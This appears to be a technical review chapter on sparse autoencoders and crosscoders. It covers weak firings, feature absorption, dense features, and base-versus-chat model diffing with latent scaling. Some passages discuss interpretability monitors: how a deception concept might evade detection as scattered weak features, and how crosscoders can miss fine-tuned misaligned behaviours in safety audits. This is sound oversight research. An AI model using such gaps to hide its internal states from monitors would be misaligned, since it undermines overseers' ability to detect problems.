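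Their dictionaries were also of a kind that tends to produce such firings, because they used ReLU with an L1 penalty and any score above zero counted as a firing. Many of those scores would probably fall below the threshold in a JumpReLU dictionary. Anthropic found some direct evidence that training matters here in June 2024, when it compared features from standard, Gated and TopK dictionaries. Raters judged the features without knowing which method had produced them. They left out the lowest values, because these looked so different across methods that they would have revealed which method was used. Changing the dictionary's training method doesn't change the language model, so at least some of what a feature does at low values must come from the dictionary.

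### Most firings are weak

In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Robert Aizi accepts that the Golden Gate Bridge feature is about the bridge at very high values, but objects to the name because such values are rare. By Anthropic's own ratings, the bridge is irrelevant to the median text on which the feature fires. Aizi estimated by eye, from the published plot, that fewer than 10% of the firings fit the name.

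The two readings of the plot are compatible. Templeton and colleagues look at how likely the bridge is to be present when the feature's value is high, while Aizi includes every value above zero. Weak firings far outnumber strong ones, so they largely determine Aizi's figure.

Weak firings hardly matter for some purposes, such as steering, because someone steering a model can turn a feature up far beyond its normal range, where its meaning is clear. They do cause problems for monitoring. Templeton and colleagues had found a feature that fires on errors in computer code, and Aizi imagines a safety system that shuts the model down when this feature fires too much. The system would raise too many false alarms, because the feature also fires on many things that aren't errors, and raising the threshold would let real errors through. For interpretation, Aizi suggested in the discussion below the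 post that analysts could treat a feature as active only above about half its maximum value, so that they would see only the strongly active concepts.

Half the maximum is an awkward cutoff because a feature's maximum is only the highest value found in the text someone searched. Searching more text can raise the maximum but never lower it, so a firing that used to count as on may then count as off. Burget (2024), in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, looked at the same plots and would trust the features only above roughly 0.3 to 0.4, which also excludes most firings. But Burget noticed that the features sometimes fire weakly on text that is about their concept, so any high cutoff discards those cases along with the irrelevant ones. Joseph Bloom, replying to Burget, pointed out that we can't tell from the plots whether the features are a bad measurement or the information inside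 the model is itself messy.

### Counting firings or weighing them

A co-author of Aizi's from earlier SAE work replied that magnitude ought to enter the calculation. Removing small values does less damage to a model's predictions than removing large ones, though it does some. So instead of counting the firings that fit the name, one could add up their values and divide by the sum of all the feature's values. Suppose a feature fires 100 times, 10 times on the bridge with a value of 5 and 90 times on other things with a value of 0.3. By count, 10% of the firings fit the name. By weight the share is

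$$\frac{10\times 5}{10\times 5 + 90\times 0.3} = \frac{50}{77} \approx 65\%.$$

The weighted figure better measures how much of the reconstruction the name covers, but an L1 dictionary inflates it. If the penalty had subtracted 0.2 from every value, the true strengths would have been 5.2 and 0.5, and the share would have been 52 out of 97, or 54%. For an alarm that goes off whenever the feature is above zero, the relevant figure is still 10%.

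The same reply gives a reason to worry about the values that a feature's name doesn't describe. A later feature in the network may combine the bridge feature with another, such as one for positive sentiment. An analyst who understands the bridge feature only at high values will understand the combination only there too. And a concept like deception might not have its own feature. It could consist of several other features being weakly active at once, each at a level that everyone ignores. This is a conjecture, and the reply mentions a result against it as applied to code. When Templeton and colleagues forced the code-error feature to a large negative value, the model went on as if the bug weren't there, so the feature evidently did much of what its name suggests.

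### Names come from the strongest examples

Part of the mismatch at low values comes from how features are named. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) compared ways of choosing the texts given to a language model before it describes a feature. Descriptions based only on the strongest examples were concise and accurate for those examples but often failed to cover the rest. Sampling at random from a broader set produced descriptions that covered more of the range but sometimes fit the strongest examples less well. Sampling evenly from each tenth of the range made some descriptions too broad to mean much, so a single short phrase may not fit a feature at every level.

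Individual texts suggest that weak firings have more than one cause. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies a model that sorts news stories by topic. One feature fires most strongly on texts about nuclear weapons, and at lower values it fires on troops going to Afghanistan and on plans for an attack. Those are related ideas, as Templeton and colleagues proposed. Another feature seems to be about the space shuttle, but at lower values it fires on "enterprise" where the word refers to the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise and not the shuttle of that name, which looks more like confusion over a word. If one feature can do both, no single explanation will cover its low range.

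### How close firings are to the threshold

Some methods ignore magnitude and record only which features are on. They would be unreliable if most of what they record is weak and irrelevant. Anthropic encountered this problem in September 2025 when comparing English texts with French versions of them. It measured similarity as the number of features on for both texts divided by the number on for either, and this ratio rose as the texts got longer. The rise might have come from the model building up a fuller understanding shared between the languages, or from spurious firings inflating the overlap.

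To test whether spurious firings were causing the trend, the researchers compared the first sentences of matching paragraphs with the last ones. Sentences don't on average get longer through a paragraph, so spurious firings should cause about the same overlap in both places. But the last sentences overlapped more, while in unrelated paragraphs the first sentences did. Both results fit the idea of a fuller understanding, and spurious firings don't seem to have caused the trend. There could still be many of them, since the test didn't separate weak firings from strong ones.

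In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) measured how strongly features fire in Google's Gemma-3-27B, using JumpReLU dictionaries of 16,384 features. Karne ran 3,600 short texts through the model and counted a feature as on if its value at the text's last token was above zero. Layer 31 had 80,578 firings, about 22 per text. The median firing was 1.67 times the feature's own firing threshold, and 11.6% of firings were within 10% of the threshold. Karne concludes that counting every value above zero picks out features that are genuinely engaged, not noise at the threshold.

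In this dictionary, most features that were on were more than barely above the threshold. On average, though, each text had two or three features so close to it that a slightly lower score would have switched them off. These dictionaries were at the sparse end of the range, chosen to have only 10 to 20 features on at a time, and one with lower thresholds might have more features that are barely on. The measurement covers only one layer and one token per text.

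A feature can exceed its threshold by a comfortable margin without its name fitting the text. The median threshold in layer 31 was about 339, and 1.67 times that is 566. If the feature's maximum value were 2,000, 566 would be 28% of it, so the feature would be off under Aizi's rule despite being well above its threshold. To test whether the name fits better as the margin grows, someone would have to rate the texts for relevance, as Templeton and colleagues did, and plot the ratings against the margin.

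### When a feature is off and the concept is there

The evidence so far covers only tokens on which a feature fires, so it tells us about the feature's specificity, not its sensitivity. As a basic check of sensitivity, Templeton and colleagues tested the bridge feature on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and it fired strongly.

Karne's main experiment is a more systematic test. It starts from features that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels describe a topic. If such a feature tracks the topic, it should also fire on the same sentence in Serbian. In layer 31, the layer with the comfortable margins, the features missed 9.2% of English rewordings and 21.5% of Serbian versions. In layer 53 the figures were 7.3% and 30.1%. Serbian has two alphabets that correspond letter for letter, and in layer 53 the features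 missed 34.6% of sentences in Cyrillic and 25.6% of the identical sentences in Latin script. For example, a feature labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in every version except Serbian Cyrillic. The margins of the features that did fire don't show how close the others came to firing. Karne also notes that a more general feature may have fired instead.

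Something similar happens even within English, though there the replacement is a more specific feature. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied features for the first letter of a word in Gemma-2-2B. One feature seemed to mean "starts with S" and fired on most such words, but not on "short", even though the model could spell it. A separate feature for the word "short" fired instead.

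The cause is the sparsity penalty. Let $\mathbf{p}$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $\mathbf{c}$ the direction for "short", both of length one and at right angles, and suppose the activation on the word "short" is $\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}$. A tidy dictionary needs two features for it, each with a magnitude of 1. But a dictionary can also replace $\mathbf{c}$ with the mixed direction

$$\mathbf{d} = \frac{\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}}{\sqrt 2}$$

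and rebuild the activation exactly from this one feature, with a magnitude of $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. That lowers the count of active features from 2 to 1 and the sum of magnitudes from 2 to 1.41. Other words that start with S cost the same as before, and "short" never occurs without starting with S, so the dictionary never needs $\mathbf{c}$ alone. Training therefore favours the mixture, as long as the "starts with S" feature learns to stay off on "short". Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

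An experiment with artificial data containing four concepts reproduced the effect. The SAE recovered all four concepts when they occurred independently. When one concept occurred only alongside a broader one, the broader concept's feature stopped firing wherever the narrower concept was present.

In Gemma, the "short" feature still carried the absorbed "starts with S" information. Its alignment with a probe for "starts with S" was only about a fifth of the main feature's, but its magnitude was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from the feature, ablating it had little effect.

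"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every language-model SAE it tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the SAE's size or sparsity didn't eliminate it. Very sparse SAEs tended to have first-letter features that seldom fired wrongly but missed many words. Features in less sparse SAEs missed fewer words but fired wrongly more often. None of the SAEs identified first letters as well as an ordinary linear probe.

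In absorption, a feature stays off on some tokens that fit its concept because its encoder has learned to give them a low score, so lowering the threshold may not turn it back on. For example, a feature for deception might well stay at zero on a kind of deception that has its own feature. These omissions can look arbitrary to anyone who knows only the feature's name.

### Features that are on much of the time

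Some features fire on 10% to 50% of all tokens. In 2024, Anthropic saw more of these dense features in Gated and TopK dictionaries. A few runs had several that fired on 20% to 50% of tokens with no clear explanation, which worried the researchers. These features might have been a by-product of the new training methods.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested that idea. They took the directions of the dense features in one layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed everything along those directions from the model's activations, and trained a new dictionary on what was left. Hardly any dense features appeared in it. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary features didn't have this effect. So the dense features reflect something already in the model, which dictionary training picks up.

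Many of these features come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, with one covering the positive side of a line and the other the negative side. Knowing that one feature in a pair is on therefore isn't very informative. Some pairs in the middle layers also seem to change their meaning with the text. In one passage a pair separated facts about a casino from its search for a buyer, and in another it separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model along the pairs that worked best and had a judge model compare the output with examples. The judge called it unclear in about 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. A fixed label would be wrong for these features most of the time, no matter how strongly they fired.

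### Scores that follow a quantity

Other dense features track quantities that vary by degree. In early layers, Sun and colleagues found directions whose score tracks the distance from the start of the sentence or paragraph. Another pair of directions, near the end of the network, correlates strongly with the entropy of the model's output, which is high when the model spreads its prediction over many possible next words. The magnitude of features like these represents the quantity itself, much as in the Python model whose internal channel tracks how deeply lists are nested.

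Sun and colleagues found the position features using the raw score along each direction, ignoring the firing threshold. They suspected that the direction carries information about position even when the score is too low for the feature to fire. If so, a JumpReLU dictionary deletes some usable information on every token where such a feature is off. But their correlations combine tokens above and below the threshold, so they don't show how much information the low scores alone carry.

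Knowing whether scores for concepts such as anger or fear rise with intensity would be more useful for monitoring. Anthropic has identified directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) repeated part of that work on two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*. They had models write short stories about each emotion, averaged the activations over the stories, and removed components that also appear in neutral text. The resulting directions differed mainly along an axis that matched human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. The correlations were up to 0.76 and 0.83 in the two open models, compared with 0.81 in Claude.

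The second axis matched ratings of arousal (how agitated or calm an emotion is), but less well. The correlation reached 0.45 with stories written by Gemma and was at most 0.21 with stories written by Apertus.

These results describe how the emotions are arranged relative to each other. Furious and annoyed can have different directions even if neither score rises as a character gets angrier. A test of intensity would keep the emotion fixed and vary its strength, for example by making an insult mild in one story and severe in the next, and check whether the score along a single direction rises with it. If it did, a low score for anger could mean mild anger, and choosing a threshold would mean choosing how much anger counts.

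### What the texts leave open

A score can rise perfectly with intensity even if the model never uses it. Conversely, Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation, although the texts that activate it show no simple pattern. Someone rating its activations for relevance to the preceding text might well dismiss it as noise.

Templeton and colleagues set the bridge feature to ten times the highest value it reached in the text they searched, and Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This is good evidence that the direction affects the output at that extreme value, but it doesn't show whether values near the bottom of the range make any difference. An ablation could test this by setting the weak values to zero, leaving the strong ones unchanged, and measuring whether the model's predictions get worse.

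## False absence when two models are compared

In the dictionaries described so far, a zero means that a feature is off on one token. When researchers compare two models, a zero can lead them to conclude that one model lacks a concept altogether. In the best-studied case, a dictionary with an L1 penalty led to about three thousand such conclusions, and most of them failed a later check.

Developers build a chat model by further training a base model, which has only learned to continue text, to answer users. Comparing the two models' activations, which is called model diffing, might reveal what the extra training added. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) wonder whether model diffing could have warned OpenAI that a model update was extremely sycophantic.

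### One dictionary for two models

If we train a separate SAE on each model, we have no guarantee that the features of one match the features of the other. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed a single dictionary for both, which they call a crosscoder. The two models read the same text, and the encoder combines their activations into one value $f_j$ for each feature. Each feature has two directions, one for rebuilding each model's activation:

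$$\mathbf{h}^{\text{base}} \approx \mathbf{b}^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}} \approx \mathbf{b}^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} .$$

If only the chat model has a concept, the feature's base direction does not help reconstruct activations, and training should shrink it to zero. Lindsey and colleagues therefore compared the lengths of each feature's two directions. They trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, and the features fell into three clear groups. Most had directions of similar length in both models, while between four and five thousand per model had a substantial direction in that model only. These exclusive features seemed to represent concepts that only one model had, though Lindsey and colleagues called their results preliminary and could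 not immediately interpret most of them.

A concept that the base model lacks should produce a base direction of length zero, but other causes could produce the same result, so a length of zero doesn't establish that the concept is absent. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found two such causes in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, both of which come from the L1 penalty.

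### Complete shrinkage

The crosscoder's penalty charges each feature for its value times the sum of its two lengths:

$$\lambda \sum_j f_j \left(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right).$$

Suppose both models represent a concept along the same direction, but the base model does so more weakly. Hold the feature's value fixed at $f$, let $b$ be the concept's true strength in the base model, and let $\beta$ be the length that the crosscoder gives the base direction. The part of the loss that depends on $\beta$ is

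$$\tfrac12 (fb - f\beta)^2 + \lambda f \beta .$$

This is soft thresholding again, applied this time to the length of a direction, and the best length is

$$\beta = \max\left(b - \frac{\lambda}{f},\; 0\right).$$ With $f = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, every length loses 0.25:

| | True strength | Learned length |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 1 | 0.75 |
| Base model, weak concept | 0.2 | 0 |
| Base model, stronger concept | 0.4 | 0.15 |

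The weak concept is present in the base model at a fifth of its strength in the chat model, but the crosscoder represents it as absent from the base model. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. Trained crosscoders, like trained SAEs, follow the formula only approximately.

The stronger concept is in trouble too. Minder and colleagues compare the lengths with a score that runs from 0 to 1:

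$$\Delta_{\text{norm}} = \frac12\left(\frac{\|\mathbf{d}^{\text{chat}}\| - \|\mathbf{d}^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|\mathbf{d}^{\text{chat}}\|, \|\mathbf{d}^{\text{base}}\|)} + 1\right).$$

They call a feature shared if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6, base-only below 0.1 and chat-only above 0.9. A score of 0.9 means the base direction is a fifth as long as the chat direction. The stronger concept's direction has a length of 0.15 in the base model and 0.75 in the chat model, so it scores exactly 0.9, although the base model represents the concept at 40% of the chat model's strength.

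Much of this happens because the penalty adds the two lengths. An alternative is to treat the two directions as a single long vector and penalise its length, $\sqrt{\|\mathbf{d}^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|\mathbf{d}^{\text{chat}}\|^2}$. If the chat direction has length 1 and the base direction 0.1, shortening the base direction a little reduces this joint length by only about a tenth as much as it reduces the sum. The reduction per unit of length shrinks to zero as the base direction does, whereas under the sum it stays constant. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that the sum encourages exclusive features and that the joint length does not yield them. Lindsey and colleagues had chosen the sum partly for that reason. Because the loss favours a clean split into three groups, the split is weaker evidence about the models than it looks.

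### Latent decoupling

The other error can occur even when a concept is equally strong in both models. Leaving out $\lambda$, a feature with a value of 2 and a base direction and a chat direction, each of length 1, has a penalty of $2 \times (1 + 1) = 4$. The same activations can be reconstructed by two features that fire on the same tokens at the same value, one with only the base direction and one with only the chat direction. Their total penalty is $2 \times (1 + 0) + 2 \times (0 + 1) = 4$. The L1 loss therefore doesn't distinguish between the two solutions, but in the second, a concept that both models share appears as a base-only feature and a chat-only feature. Minder and colleagues call this latent decoupling.

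The split has an advantage when the two models use the concept on overlapping but different sets of texts. A faithful dictionary then needs three features: one for the texts on which both models use the concept, and one for each model's remaining texts. The split version has the same penalty but needs only two features, which frees a place in the dictionary. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found something similar in artificial data. They varied how often a concept was active in both models at once, and concepts with little overlap were represented by pairs of exclusive features.

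A penalty that counts active features does distinguish the two solutions, because on a text where both models use the concept, it counts the shared feature once and the split pair twice. Minder and colleagues therefore expected BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features without penalizing lengths, to avoid both errors.

### Latent scaling

To find out whether an apparently chat-only concept is present in the base model, Minder and colleagues fit it to the base model's activations directly. They take the feature's values and its chat direction, and find the multiplier that makes them match a target $\mathbf{y}$ as closely as possible over many tokens:

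$$\beta_j = \underset{\beta}{\text{argmin}} \sum_i \left\|\beta\, f_j(x_i)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} - \mathbf{y}_i\right\|^2 .$$

The method, latent scaling, adapts the multipliers that Wright and Sharkey used to correct shrinkage in ordinary SAEs. Minder and colleagues compute it for two targets in each model. One is the error, meaning whatever part of the activation the other features fail to rebuild. The other is the crosscoder's reconstruction. Dividing the base model's multiplier by the chat model's gives two ratios:

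$$\nu^{\varepsilon} = \frac{\beta^{\varepsilon,\text{base}}}{\beta^{\varepsilon,\text{chat}}}, \qquad \nu^{r} = \frac{\beta^{r,\text{base}}}{\beta^{r,\text{chat}}} .$$

In the weak-concept example, the chat direction has length 0.75. The best multiplier is $0.2/0.75 \approx 0.27$ for the base error and $1/0.75 \approx 1.33$ for the chat error. The error ratio is 0.2, the concept's true relative strength, because the shrinkage of the chat direction cancels out.

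Latent decoupling needs the reconstruction ratio. When a base-only twin has already rebuilt the concept, none of it remains in the base model's error, and the error ratio looks innocent. The expected patterns are:

| What has happened | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Only the chat model has the concept | near 0 | low |
| Complete shrinkage | raised | low |
| Latent decoupling | near 0 | high |
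| An ordinary shared feature | near 1 | near 1 |

Minder and colleagues accept a feature as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The reconstruction cut-off is looser because directions overlap, so other features reconstruct a little of almost any concept. A concept that passes the test can still be weakly present in the base model. The weak concept above has an error ratio exactly at the cut-off, and it would have passed at a strength of 0.19.

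### The results on Gemma 2

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, at layer 13 of 26. Each had 73,728 features, with about 100 active at a time. Sorted by length alone, the features looked like this:

| | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

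Chat-tuning thus appears to add nearly 24 times as many new concepts under the L1 crosscoder as under the BatchTopK crosscoder, for the same layer of the same two models. Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features failed the latent scaling test. Many had reconstruction ratios in the range of ordinary shared features, and error ratios went up to about 0.5. In 109 pairs, a chat-only and a base-only feature had almost the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9), as latent decoupling predicts.

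In about 60% of those pairs, the two features mostly fired strongly on different texts. Both models seem to represent the concept the same way, but they use it on different occasions. In these pairs, the chat-only feature reflects a real change, but "the base model lacks this concept" is the wrong description of it.

Most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's 134 chat-only features passed. Their error ratios were close to zero, and their reconstruction ratios did not overlap with those of shared features. Across features, the length score correlated well with the latent scaling measures (0.73 for the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 for the error ratio). Length is therefore a reasonable guide to which features are chat-specific in this crosscoder, but a poor one in the L1 crosscoder. To compare equal numbers, Minder and colleagues also took the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the most chat-heavy length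 scores. At every cut-off, more of these features passed than L1 features.

The two crosscoders differed in more than the penalty. For instance, the L1 crosscoder's directions started training at length 0.05 and the BatchTopK crosscoder's at length 1, because training was sensitive to this choice. This difference in starting length may account for some of the gap in the counts. But the L1 features also failed a test of the activations themselves, in the two ways expected from the loss.

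The surviving features are also easier to understand. One fires at 48 when a user says the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and at 0 when the user says Paris. Another, for personal questions to the model, reaches 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?". In the L1 crosscoder, the features most affected by the two errors scored worst on interpretability, which may partly explain the trouble Lindsey and colleagues had with theirs.

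### How much of the chat model's behaviour the features carry

A feature could pass latent scaling and still make no difference to what the chat model writes. To test this, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activation at layer 13, moved it toward the chat model's by adding the contributions of a chosen set of features along their chat directions, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured how far the resulting next-token predictions were from the chat model's own using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical. With no features added, the divergence measures the full gap between the models at that layer.

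On 512 conversations, Minder and colleagues found that using all the features closed 59% of the gap over whole responses and 78% over the first nine tokens they measured, where the models differ most. The two crosscoders closed almost the same share of the gap, but they differed in which features closed it. Minder and colleagues split the BatchTopK crosscoder's 3,176 most chat-heavy features into halves by length score. On the early tokens, the top half closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the two halves performed about the same over whole responses, and the half scored as less chat-specific did better on the early tokens. When they ranked the L1 features by latent scaling instead, the top half nearly matched BatchTopK's on the early tokens.

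The strongest evidence against the old practice is that, among the L1 features with a base direction near zero, having an even shorter one did not predict whether a feature mattered to the chat model's behaviour. The L1 crosscoder contained the relevant information, but the length score didn't reveal it.

However, the chat-specific features are far from a full account of chat-tuning. Dumas and colleagues report that, over whole responses, the crosscoder's reconstruction and its error each close around 60% of the gap. (The two overlap, so they need not add up to 100%.) They also report that the crosscoder features with low latent-scaling ratios close only about 10% to 20% of the gap. Copying the chat model's activations at only the special tokens that mark conversation turns worked as well as adding the best half of the features, or slightly better.

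Dumas and colleagues got better results with a simpler tool, an SAE trained on the difference between the two models' activations. Its reconstruction closed 88% of the gap, with 30% left in its error. So when a crosscoder shows no feature for a change in behaviour, the change may well be in the part of the activation that the crosscoder did not reconstruct.

### What the repair leaves open

The new verdict still depends on cut-offs, and researchers choose very different ones. The length scores differ slightly in their formulas, but all of them can be restated as the greatest length that a direction may have in one model, relative to the other, before the feature stops counting as exclusive:

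| Source | Exclusive if the score is beyond | Greatest relative length |
|---|---|---|
| Mishra-Sharma and colleagues | 0.05 or 0.95 | 5% |
| Minder and colleagues | 0.1 or 0.9 | 20% |
| Chaudhari and colleagues | 0.3 or 0.7 | 60% |

The last row comes from Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) fits new cut-offs for every training run, so the same pair of lengths can count as shared in one run and exclusive in another. For latent scaling, Dumas and colleagues use a single ratio with a cut-off of 0.3. The choice of cut-off would be harmless if the values formed clear clusters with a gap between them, but Chaudhari and colleagues found no such clusters when they compared two small models trained separately from scratch.

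Their standard crosscoder also made the opposite error, classing many features as shared although each feature's directions in the two models were nearly unrelated. Similar lengths show that a feature helps reconstruct both models' activations, but not that it represents the same thing in each.

BatchTopK has its own bias towards shared features. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature that lowers the reconstruction loss by 0.6 in each model, 1.2 in total, is chosen over a chat-only feature that lowers it by 1.0 in one. The crosscoder can therefore miss a small but important change. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, tested ten models that had each learned something narrow, such as a false fact about baking or a habit of giving risky financial advice. Standard BatchTopK crosscoders found a feature that controlled the new behaviour in at most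 half of the models. For the rest, an analyst would have reported another kind of false absence, concluding that fine-tuning had added nothing of note.

Kassem and colleagues' remedy is to reserve most of the dictionary for differences and add a loss term for predicting them. It succeeded on all ten models. They also compared a model with an identical copy of itself to check that the method doesn't produce false differences. Each copy's share of a feature's combined length stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, close to the expected half. The same check would be worth running on an L1 crosscoder. It would probably show no complete shrinkage, which requires an existing difference in strength, but it could still show latent decoupling.

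Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, force some features to have no direction in one of the models. They report that a direction's length is practically never exactly zero in a standard BatchTopK crosscoder. Their version sets some lengths to zero by construction, so a zero can't count as evidence of absence, and other tests are needed to establish it. On artificial data, the forced features recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts but usually also produced more false ones. Jiralerspong and Bricken think this is the right trade for a safety audit, where missing a feature is worse than reporting a spurious one. That seems reasonable if someone checks the candidates afterwards. There can be many to check, as Anthropic notes that a single comparison can turn up thousands of unique features.

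Even a correct verdict of "exclusive" describes a direction and doesn't show that the other model lacks the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B but not in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Llama lacks a matching direction that affects its behaviour in the same way, but they point out that it may know the concept perfectly well.

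If adding the "new" direction to the base model changes its answers, then its later layers can act on that direction, but the model may not already have had the concept. Kassem and colleagues added such a direction, and the base model began to give the misaligned answers of its fine-tuned version. They concluded that the capability was already there but normally inactive. The baking example shows why this inference is risky. Fine-tuning had implanted the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. The base model rejected the claim when asked but endorsed it once the researchers added the direction, although it presumably never held that belief.

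Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept that chat-tuning created from an old one that the model now uses on different texts. They got similar results when they repeated the latent-scaling comparison on Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and on an L1 crosscoder that another group had trained on Gemma. They ran the causal test only on Gemma 2 2B. Each comparison covers a single layer, so a concept missing from the base model at layer 13 could still be present at layer 20.

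## Replacing magnitudes with on and off values

Small feature values make it hard to decide whether a concept is active. One response is to allow each feature only two values, on and off. Some researchers train dictionaries with this restriction, while others take a trained network and convert its values afterwards. If the result performs nearly as well as the original, that is some evidence that the exact values were noise, but the strength of that evidence depends on how the test measured performance.

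### Dictionaries with two values

Quirke and colleagues start from a TopK dictionary, which keeps the $k$ largest scores on each token, and add a step that replaces every positive value with 1:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\text{Binarise}\big[\text{TopK}(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})\big]+\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} .$$

A binary feature adds the same vector to the reconstruction every time it is on. Suppose an ordinary feature has a value of 3 on one token and 0.6 on another. The best single value for a binary feature to use on both is 1.8, which is 1.2 too low on the first token and 1.2 too high on the second. Other features must correct the difference, or it stays in the reconstruction error. The jump from 0 to 1 also has no useful slope, so training uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead.

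Most of the experiments use a relative of the SAE called a skip-transcoder. It takes the input of one of the model's feed-forward blocks and predicts the block's output, using dictionary features plus a linear map from input to output. The linear map still passes on continuous values, so even the binary version doesn't have to represent everything with on/off features. The language models are SmolLM2-135M and SmolLM2-1.7B, two small open models.

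To measure interpretability, Quirke and colleagues took 100 features from each of four layers. Another model, Llama 3.1, saw 40 texts on which a feature fires and wrote an explanation of it. It then used the explanation to judge 50 further texts on which the feature fires and 50 random ones on which it doesn't. In the "detection" task it judged whether the feature fires anywhere in the text, and in the "fuzzing" task whether a highlighted token is one that the feature responds to. The score, known as $F_1$, is

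$$F_1 = \frac{2h}{2h+w+m} ,$$

where $h$ counts the active texts that Llama recognises, $m$ the active texts that it misses, and $w$ the other texts that it wrongly accepts. If it recognises 40 of the 50 active texts and wrongly accepts 10 of the others, $F_1$ is 80/100, or 0.8. The active texts came from every tenth of the feature's range, so an explanation that fits only the strong values loses points.

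One feature from an ordinary dictionary illustrates the problem. In its top seven deciles, it fires on several kinds of token inside Python documentation strings. In the lower deciles, it fires on many kinds of text that isn't code. Llama's explanation, special characters and symbols used in places such as comments and code blocks, fits only the upper part of the range. Binarising this feature after training would keep the stray firings and count them as much as the real ones. The hope is that a dictionary trained with two values will learn to avoid stray firings, because it can no longer limit the effect of a stray firing by keeping it small.

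On the smaller model, this seems to work at first, since binary features matched or beat continuous ones on the fuzzing task in every layer and at every $k$. But replacing the real block's output with the binary dictionary's raised the model's cross-entropy loss more than replacing it with the continuous dictionary's did. In layer 9, the most frequent binary feature was on for over half of all tokens, while no continuous feature was on for more than 10%. Quirke and colleagues print examples for only one such binary feature, which fires on text about loan applications, dieting, cyclones and the United States Capitol, with no visible theme.

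When they weighted each feature's score by how often it fires, the advantage disappeared, and the continuous features often scored slightly higher. A few dense features can cause this. Suppose 99 features are each on for 0.1% of tokens and score 0.9, and one is on for half of all tokens and scores 0.4. The plain average is 0.895, but the weighted average is 0.48 because the dense feature accounts for more than four-fifths of all firings. A researcher who wants one good feature to study can use the plain average. The weighted average is right for someone who reads off whatever is on for a given token, because they will see features in proportion to how often those features fire.

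A high score doesn't guarantee a good detector either. One binary feature, for words such as "search", "looking" and "quest", scored perfectly on both tasks. Yet it missed several such words in the same texts where it fired, including a "Search" in a list of book titles. The scoring couldn't catch these misses because the texts where the feature didn't fire were random, and random texts seldom mention searching. Making a feature binary doesn't by itself improve its sensitivity.

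Quirke and colleagues also ran a sparse-probing test, which trains classifiers for labelled concepts on a dictionary's features. They repeated the test after fine-tuning the dictionaries to disturb the language model's predictions less.

| Layer | Continuous | Binary | Continuous, fine-tuned | Binary, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 69.1 | 64.0 |
| 9 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 60.4 | 67.8 |
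| 18 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| 27 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 74.5 | 77.3 |

They write that the binary dictionaries did worse until both kinds were fine-tuned, but in their table the binary ones lead in three of the four layers both before and after fine-tuning. The exception is layer 0. Even there, another binary variant reached 69.5 by dividing the features into groups and turning on the highest scorer in each. So at least for this use, on/off values did no clear harm.

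### Does the ambiguity move elsewhere?

Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information an ordinary dictionary keeps in its low values has moved into the dense features. If so, a dictionary can't get rid of polysemanticity, the tendency of one feature to respond to several unrelated things, because suppressing it in one place makes it return in another form. They suggest that trying to break activations down completely into interpretable parts may be misguided, though they say they "suspect but cannot prove" this.

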